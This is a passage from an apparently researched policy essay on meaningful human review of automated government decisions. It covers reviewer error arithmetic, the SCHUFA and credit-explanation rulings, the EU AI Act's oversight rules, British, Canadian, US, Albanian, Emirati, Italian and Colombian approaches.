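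The researchers suggest several reasons for this. The workers heard the call itself. They also had time to look up the family's history in the county's database, where the information was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. The study can't separate these causes, and it doesn't show whether staff who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

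The Allegheny and Polish systems both made it harder for staff to disagree. Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval, which is, if anything, a greater obstacle than the typed justification required in Poland. Yet they rejected a third of the mandatory labels, while the Polish counsellors changed about one profile in 170. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the Allegheny label applied only to the highest scores and risk was never meant to be the only factor in the decision. Still, they show that requiring a reason for each override does not by itself make people approve automated decisions without scrutiny.

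### When review makes things worse

A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also overturn its correct decisions. Whether review reduces errors depends on how likely the reviewer is to do each, and on how often the machine is wrong.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 percent of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors but also overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions. The reviewer therefore fixes 30 of the 100 wrong decisions but wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 correct ones. After review, 115 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 11.5 percent, compared with 10 percent without review.

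In general,

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. The reviewer in the example would have to catch more than 45 percent of the errors, or overturn fewer than 3.3 percent of the correct outputs, to be worth having on grounds of accuracy.

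The same reviewer can be an asset to a bad system and a liability to a good one:

| Error rate of the system alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 24.5% |
| 93%, as in the unreviewed MiDAS findings | about 65% |

Review by this reviewer does as much harm as good when the system errs in about one case in seven, and more harm than good when it errs less often. An agency that improves its software without changing how people check it could therefore make review harmful without noticing. At the other end of the table, review prevents many of a very inaccurate system's errors but still leaves far too many, which is roughly what the audit in Michigan found.

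The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and they often aren't. If the 1,000 cases are all accusations of fraud, the reviewer clears 30 innocent people but also lets 45 guilty ones go. An agency that considers a false accusation more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed fraud should keep the reviewer, despite the higher error rate. Most people would probably put the ratio well above 1.5.

The arithmetic shows that review does not necessarily improve accuracy. It does not cover responsibility or respect, the other reasons for involving a person. An agency that gives accuracy as its reason should know all three numbers. It can estimate them by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the machine's output.

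### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by machine. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues from the research that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore do damage by making bad systems look safe.

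His evidence goes well beyond his own experiments. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool's recommendation would have released, and these departures more often disadvantage Black defendants. Explanations, which policymakers often favour as a remedy, can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

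The claim about legitimacy has two parts. The first is that a promise of human review ends a debate that should have continued. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that such scores were unreliable but allowed judges to use them as long as they informed sentences without determining them. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that those changes raise the same concerns that troubled the court.

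Human review also affects who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers. The same chief had admitted that the system misidentified people 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen to buy the system. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, and a policy of human oversight helps create it by letting the people who bought or sold the system blame someone else.

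One reply is that most of the failures involved reviewers who lacked training, time, information or authority, and that results change when reviewers have them. The Allegheny workers are the best evidence for this. *How Context Matters* (2025), which covers Polish job centres, also supports it. The paper argues that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their circumstances, and it identifies four kinds of factors that shaped oversight in the job centres: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this view, the decisions of a counsellor who has five minutes and a warning on the screen reflect conditions at the job centre more than human psychology.

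Green anticipates some of this. He cites the Allegheny study, accepts that research has not settled how effective human oversight can be, and considers it promising to make people decide first. But he has doubts about the task itself, because agencies buy software that outperforms their staff in at least some respects, then ask the same staff to check it, which is harder than making the original decision.

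That argument is strong only when the reviewer and the machine have the same information. A reviewer can notice that a model is using the wrong family history, or see from a payslip that a claimant earned nothing in March, without being better than the model at statistics. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the facts, and forecasting, where every judge and every model will often be wrong. Most checks on past income are diagnosis, but predicting who will miss court or stay unemployed is forecasting, where a human reviewer has much less to offer.

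The four conditions in the reply are probably not equally important. Independent information, with enough time to use it, seems to matter most, because even a well-trained reviewer with full authority can only guess if all they see is a score. Authority is necessary but clearly not sufficient, since Polish counsellors had it on paper and participants in the experiments had it completely. The evidence for training is the weakest. This ranking is a judgement based on a handful of studies, and an experiment that varied all four conditions with real caseworkers could overturn it.

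Green's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of review works. The agency would have to publish the explanation and evidence and get approval through a democratic process before using the system. Under his proposal, adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated basic rights or was untrustworthy.

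An obvious weakness of Green's procedure is that it relies on agencies to be candid. Dutch authorities misled parliament, and the Polish ministry refused to disclose its scoring rules until a court ordered it to. But some faults would be hard to hide in a document that anyone could read. Before sending the first debt notice, the Australian government would have had to publish its reasons for dividing a year's income by 26, and the lawyers and tribunal members who later rejected the method could have objected then.

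## How courts and legislators defined real human involvement, 2019 to 2026

The Polish counsellors who changed one profile in 170 took part in every decision, so on a literal reading none of those decisions was "solely automated". Since 2019, courts, regulators and legislators have moved away from that reading. They increasingly look at what the reviewer knew and did, and sometimes at whether the machine's output had determined the outcome before any reviewer saw it. In the EU, a decision without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, such a decision is now usually lawful, but the person affected gets extra rights.

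### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

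In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, so the court read it broadly enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was easy to establish because a computer produced the score. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

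The court then considered the narrower reading, under which only the bank's refusal would count as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

Most of the court's reasoning depends on that finding about the bank's habits. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from obvious that a score was a decision, and that the court relied on the German judges' description of the bank's habits to settle the point. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, written by lawyers for Law360, concludes that in practice any bank staff who took part were nearly always following the score. If the score is the decision, an employee who handles the application afterwards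 cannot make it a human decision, because it has already been made.

The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". The Polish counsellors left more than 99 percent of profiles unchanged, so those profiles would very probably have counted as decisions. The Allegheny call workers rejected a third of the tool's mandatory labels, so those labels probably would not have counted. Many systems will fall between these two, and the rate of agreement can mislead. A lender who checks payslips independently may reach the same answer as the score in 95 percent of cases without relying on it much. What staff do when the score conflicts with the rest of the file would be better evidence.

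The judgment also settled that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle" rather than a right to object, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The court extended the article's minimum safeguards, such as human intervention on request, to automated decisions that national law authorises. A state may not authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles, which include accuracy, so a statute permitting income averaging like Robodebt's would have been hard to defend under the GDPR.

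Suppose a contractor scores benefit claimants for fraud, and the agency charges nearly everyone above a certain score. After SCHUFA, the contractor's score is probably the decision, so the contractor would need a legal basis for producing it and have to answer claimants who ask how it works. If the score only selects files for investigators, who then clear many of the claimants, it probably is not a decision. The case is less clear where one agency does both the scoring and the charging, because the court was worried about three-party arrangements. The older test still applies there, and the agency has to show that its caseworkers actually influenced the result.

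### Explanations a claimant can use

A second credit case, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerned the secrecy OQ had faced. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing too weak. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing this ruling asked the CJEU what that information should contain.

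The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

A claimant in Michigan might have learned from such an explanation that an employer had reported wages for a week in which the claimant reported none, and that there would have been no charge if the two reports had matched. The claimant would then have known which payslip to look for.

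People need to know how a decision was made as well as what would have changed it. The department could have truthfully written in a Robodebt letter that a lower annual income would have meant no debt, without revealing that it had divided the year's income by 26. The duty to describe the procedure actually applied would have required it to disclose that calculation.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. However, the right to an explanation helps only people who know to ask for one.

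### Review before the harm

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing the fine.

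The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing of review matters because a driver loses income from the moment of deactivation, and an appeal that succeeds a month later comes too late to pay that month's rent. Michigan's appeal period came after the accusation but at least before any deductions.

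### The overseer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a law about products, and it approaches human involvement through the design of the system. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI. That category includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

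- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a personal essay by a British government scientific adviser, credits rules like Article 14 of the AI Act with addressing what oversight consists of, when human presence is easily treated as a yes-or-no matter. This is an advance on the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 14 lists what an overseer must be *able* to do, and does not require the overseer to review any particular case. An agency could comply with it while running a system that decides thousands of claims a day, with one well-trained person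 watching for malfunctions. Article 22, which applies alongside the AI Act, would still govern whether the individual decisions were lawful.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system presents a serious enough risk. It must tell people when it uses high-risk AI to make, or help make, decisions about them. Those people can ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

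Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and describe how human oversight will work. This is fairly close to the written justification that Green wanted from agencies, but weaker. The agency notifies a national authority of the results but does not need anyone's approval, and the Act does not expressly require evidence that the agency's reviewers catch errors.

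Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The value of the second check depends on how independent the two people are. If each wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If both look at the same blurred image beside the same confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 30 percent. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, EU or national law can waive the check if legislators consider it disproportionate.

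The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes from "AI" any software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would almost certainly have fallen outside Article 14, and MiDAS might have too, if it only compared records according to fixed criteria. The Dutch risk model for childcare benefits would have been covered if it learned its weights from past cases. This distinction, which the GDPR does not make, is odd because a crude formula can do as much harm as a sophisticated model.

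The Act also excludes AI that is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. An army's targeting software therefore needs no overseer under Article 14. If the army lent the same software to a civilian police force, the exclusion would not cover the police's use of it.

### What is in force, and what may change

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force a week earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. As of December 2026, therefore,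 no benefits agency has to comply with Article 14 yet.

Separately, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing GDPR Article 22's "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a list of the situations in which organisations may make one. Rijo describes this as an attempt to change the interpretation of the article as a prohibition. The proposal may have little effect on that interpretation, because the proposed text would allow such decisions only in the listed situations.

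Another part of the proposal, which seems more important, would loosen the present test of necessity by letting an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could still leave every application to software, as long as it offered human intervention afterwards.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The changes to the GDPR were still planned in mid-November, when Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported on a trade union institute's study that found the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. The 2016 text of Article 22 therefore still applies,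 as the CJEU interpreted it in 2023.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. EU regulators had tried to set the same requirement through guidance. Britain's statutory definition makes it much harder to argue that a person clicking to approve a decision is enough human involvement.

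The same Act makes it matter much less whether a human was really involved in a decision. Since 5 February 2026, Britain has generally permitted solely automated decisions with safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. The main restriction is on solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Such decisions need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal ground.

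This Act would therefore allow a British agency to run a system like MiDAS if its notices reached people and a human dealt with their objections. A disability benefit that depends on medical records would be harder to automate. The definition of "meaningful" would matter mainly to an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards by claiming that a caseworker had really made the decision.

Ministers can also make regulations, with the approval of both Houses, specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* drew attention to this power while the bill was before Parliament. The government could use it to require a minimum time per file, or to declare that some brief form of approval is enough.

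The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI, which predates the Act. The guidance closely follows the EU regulators' guidelines on authority, competence and actual influence. The ICO also expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and consider other relevant factors. It warns that automation bias, or a system whose output nobody can interpret, may turn decision support into solely automated decision-making. A reviewer who sees only a score cannot meet the ICO's standard. The Polish counsellors might have met it in principle, since they were talking to the person concerned, but were unlikely to do so in five minutes.

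Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in its report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This demanding standard favours the procedure that worked best in Green and Chen's experiments, in which people made their own decision before seeing the model's prediction. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

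Reviewers are only a small part of the argument in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee also objects that technology companies can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee's findings are not binding. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

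### Canada's four levels and the American threshold

In 2019, Canada's federal government tied the human role in automated decisions to how seriously those decisions could affect people. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, where the effects on people are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision.

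A system's level depends on its raw impact score, which the questionnaire produces as a percentage of the maximum. A score above 50 percent puts the system on level III or higher. Departments also get points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and data quality checks, and if they earn at least 80 percent of those points, the raw score falls by 15 percent. A system with a raw score of 55 percent would drop to about 47, which would move it from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but these measures do not replace what a person would have contributed to an individual case. The department answers the questions itself, although it has to publish the results.

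Even so, a department that knows its level can tell from the directive whether a person must make the final decision. The directive is less helpful on the quality of that decision. A person who always follows the recommendation would seem to satisfy the directive's wording, if not its purpose.

The American rules for civilian agencies set a single threshold, whereas Canada's set four levels. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition is broader than "solely automated" because the output can be a principal basis for a decision that a person makes. The memorandum lists decisions about access to important government benefits among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

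Agencies had a year to make their high-impact systems meet minimum practices. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight suited to the use and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not specify when a person must make the final decision. Like the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", it leaves that choice to the organisation that wants to use the system. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, by asking agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable.

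The memorandum does not bind private employers or the states, which run unemployment insurance. California signed a law covering private employers on 30 September 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. This second rule covers cases that a ban on sole reliance would miss, but SmarterArticles objects that the person may only check the system's conclusion against the system's own data. A supervisor who confirms a warehouse worker's low productivity by looking at the same productivity log adds little evidence.

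### The benefits system under each rule

The table shows how each set of rules would apply if an agency covered by those rules used MiDAS to send out fraud charges that nobody had reviewed.

| Rule | What is banned | What is only required | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, after the two credit rulings | The unreviewed charge, unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Human intervention on request, a chance to contest the charge, and an explanation of how the agency used the claimant's data | Data protection authorities, and claimants in court |
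| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Nothing here, since high-risk AI is allowed if it meets the requirements | If MiDAS counts as AI: a design that people can oversee, trained overseers with authority, a rights assessment, and notice to claimants | National market surveillance authorities; claimants can complain to them |
| British Act of 2025 | The unreviewed charge only if it uses sensitive data without meeting the extra conditions | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the charge | The data protection regulator, and claimants in court |
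| Canadian directive | The unreviewed charge, if the system is on level III or IV | An impact assessment, notice, an explanation, and information about how to appeal | The Treasury Board, within government |
| US memorandum of 2025 | Continued use of a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices, unless the agency waives them | Testing, monitoring, suitable oversight, and human review or appeal where appropriate | The agency itself and the Office of Management and Budget |

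The Canadian directive has the firmest rule about who decides, but claimants can't sue for a breach of it as they could under a data protection statute. They would have to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law, and might cite the directive as evidence of what fairness requires. American claimants are in a similar position, relying on constitutional due process. British claimants have rights they can enforce in court, but these are mostly rights to a human response after the decision.

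If the agency hired caseworkers who approved each charge in twenty seconds without opening the file, the charges would still be solely automated under Article 22 and the British Act. Under the Canadian directive, however, the agency could claim that a person had made the final decision, and under the American memorandum it could argue that this much oversight was suitable. To disprove either claim, a claimant would need the agency's records of how long the caseworker had the file open, what else was in it, and how often that caseworker had rejected a charge, which the agency may not have kept.

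## Human control over political and judicial decisions, 2024 to 2026

Accuracy is not a reason to require a person for political decisions or to remove one, because no fact shows whether a government should have built a hospital instead of a railway, and so error rates can't establish whether a minister or a piece of software chooses better. By contrast, a caseworker's twenty-second approval of a fraud charge can be checked against whether the claimant hid income. The other two reasons for requiring a person still apply to political decisions: someone has to answer for the choice, and the people it affects deserve a hearing. Judges decide some questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, but there are often several defensible lengths for a sentence. They answer for their choices to the law and higher courts, not to voters.

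Politicians and judges can use AI to inform a decision, draft its text or make the decision. Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, said in August 2025 that he used chatbots to inform his decisions, often asking them for a second opinion. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor then revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it. The councillors still made the decision by voting, but they didn't know who or what had written the text. Software makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone adopting it.

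The boundaries are easy to cross without noticing. A draft settles details that nobody asked about, such as a deadline or an exception, and a shortlist excludes other options. The person who adopts the draft or chooses from the shortlist controls those choices only if they notice them.

### Albania's "minister" for procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. He promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025).

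Diella's legal status was much weaker than the title of minister suggested. The president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister made him directly responsible for Diella, and a second decree appointed the rest of the cabinet. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitution offers no basis for an AI minister, because the word "minister" means a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

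Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down a provision in each decree. The court refused on 8 October 2026, by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's announcement, which goes through three possible grounds for hearing the case:

- The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
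- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute.
- It can review whether an official was eligible for office, but Diella is not an official.

The full reasoning followed a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity, which the state uses to process data in procurement. The constitutional rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

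The opposition lost largely because the court agreed with it that software can't be a minister. The court also stated that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. A losing bidder could quote this against a contract that no human official had awarded, although the statement comes from a case the court dismissed. The dissenters' solution would have been cleaner, because the ruling leaves the decrees in force and Diella keeps a title with no legal meaning.

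Most of Diella's work is still only planned. In a speech reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency adds in its summary that humans will still make the decisions. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault likewise describes a procurement expert who reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official. However, according to a headline in 24 Orë's *Rama*, the prime minister aims to conduct procurement entirely through AI.

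The timetable is also unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of next year, but according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), she said it would start this autumn. It is also uncertain who controls the software. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, citing the investigative journalists of that name, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders.

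### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have gone further than Albania in all three uses, though they have paid less attention to titles. For drafting, the cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. The Dubai Media Office announced that AI would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster by shortening research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) specifies that human legislators will approve and issue regulations.

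In June 2025 the UAE government announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). In September 2026 the cabinet approved another system, in which 32 AI assistants analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

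The most ambitious plan is to have AI agents make government decisions. In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the change.

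*UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) describes a federal decree-law, which the press reported on 8 December 2026, that bans AI from exercising the discretionary powers of federal entities but lets it analyse and recommend. The ban resembles the German rule on discretion. Federal entities must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and people keep their existing rights to challenge such decisions.

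However, the decree-law also gives federal entities one general permission to use AI in making decisions, without amending the individual statutes that give them their powers. A German authority, by contrast, needs a legal provision that permits full automation, which gives legislators a chance to consider the type of decision. How much review the Emirati law requires is also unsettled. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that AI-generated decisions need human review, whereas Al Amir describes oversight proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. The cabinet, which set the two-year target, will write the detailed regulations.

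That target may matter more than the wording. A director who asks staff to examine every recommendation properly will adopt AI more slowly, and the government has said it will assess directors partly on how fast they adopt it. Even under much milder pressure, Polish job counsellors changed very few profiles.

### Parliaments

Parliaments have mostly written guidance for themselves. In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI that recommend human oversight, risk assessment and training for members and staff. The guidelines are voluntary. They mainly cover how a parliament runs its own systems, and offer less guidance on members who privately ask a chatbot how to vote.

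Some older constitutional rules are stricter, though they were not written with AI in mind. Article 27 of the French constitution makes a member's vote personal and allows delegation only in exceptional cases, under a special statute. Software therefore could not cast a deputy's vote, but it could write the deputy's amendments and speeches and recommend how to vote on every clause. The deputy could follow every recommendation without violating the article.

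In 2025, Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented a tool that helps members write amendments. Albania's government has announced 83 AI assistants for the ruling party's members of parliament.

### Judges in Italy and Colombia

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves certain decisions for people. When courts use AI, Article 15 requires the magistrate to make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services and simpler supporting work.

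Article 15 identifies the judgements that software may not make, whereas Article 14, which covers public administration, is mainly about who is responsible for a decision. It allows authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for the resulting act. Authorities must also let people know how the system works and keep its use traceable.

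Neither article sets a test for whether a person was really involved in a decision. A judge who pastes an AI-generated assessment of the evidence into a ruling and signs it has formally made the decision. The parties could appeal against poor reasoning, but they would have trouble proving that AI wrote it. Law 132 takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, so software that only applies fixed rules probably falls outside both articles.

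Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judgment that included a judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. In January 2023 the judge, in Cartagena, heard an appeal about whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy, and he ruled for the child. One of his questions to ChatGPT was whether an autistic minor is exempt from such fees.

Colombia's Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 of August 2024 that a judge had not violated due process by consulting an AI program, because he had already made his decision and given reasons for it. The court said AI may help courts with administration and with summarising or correcting text, but may not replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence or deciding cases. Judges who use AI must disclose it and verify the output. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which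 it did that December.

The outcome of the case depended on the Cartagena judge having reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot, and Green and Chen's experiments also supported deciding first. This is a good rule for judges, but it is hard for anyone else to enforce. The Cartagena judge published his questions, but another judge could consult a chatbot before deciding, write reasons to match its answer, and not disclose having used it.

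### Which of these are binding bans

| Rule | Legal force | What it reserves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian ruling, 2026 | Reasoning in a case the court dismissed; it bans no particular use | Public powers in general |
| Emirati decree-law, 2026 | Binding ban for federal entities | Discretionary powers |
| Emirati statement on lawmaking, 2025 | Government policy | Approving and issuing regulations |
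| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines, 2024 | Not binding | Oversight of a parliament's AI systems |
| French constitution, Article 27 | Binding | A member's vote |
| Italian Law 132, Article 15 | Binding ban | Interpretation of law, assessment of evidence, and court orders |
| Italian Law 132, Article 14 | Binding limit on public authorities | The decision and sole responsibility for it |
| Colombian ruling T-323, 2024 | Binding on the parties, and a precedent for other judges | Judicial reasoning, evidence and decisions |

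The binding rules all forbid software from making the final decision, but they do much less to prevent a person from making it without thinking. The Colombian ruling comes closest to addressing this problem because it requires judges to verify the software's output, which means they must at least read it.

### What carries over from weapons

Four conditions from the weapons debate apply to government with little change. The person must understand the system, have time to consider its output, have the authority to refuse it, and be responsible for the result.

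To understand a recommendation from an AI adviser, a minister needs to know which options it rejected and what aim its designers gave it. A recommendation to close rural clinics, for example, may follow from an instruction to minimise cost per patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is hard to apply to political decisions because parties disagree about which reasons a system should respond to.

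Time for human review should be easier to provide in government than in war, because a cabinet usually sets its own deadlines, while a ship's crew can't delay an incoming missile. A government that has no time to read what it adopts has generally chosen to be in that position, so it can't appeal to the need for speed that justifies automatic missile defences.

Authority to refuse has to include freedom from punishment for refusing. The Emirati assessments put that freedom at risk, even though ministers can formally reject any recommendation.

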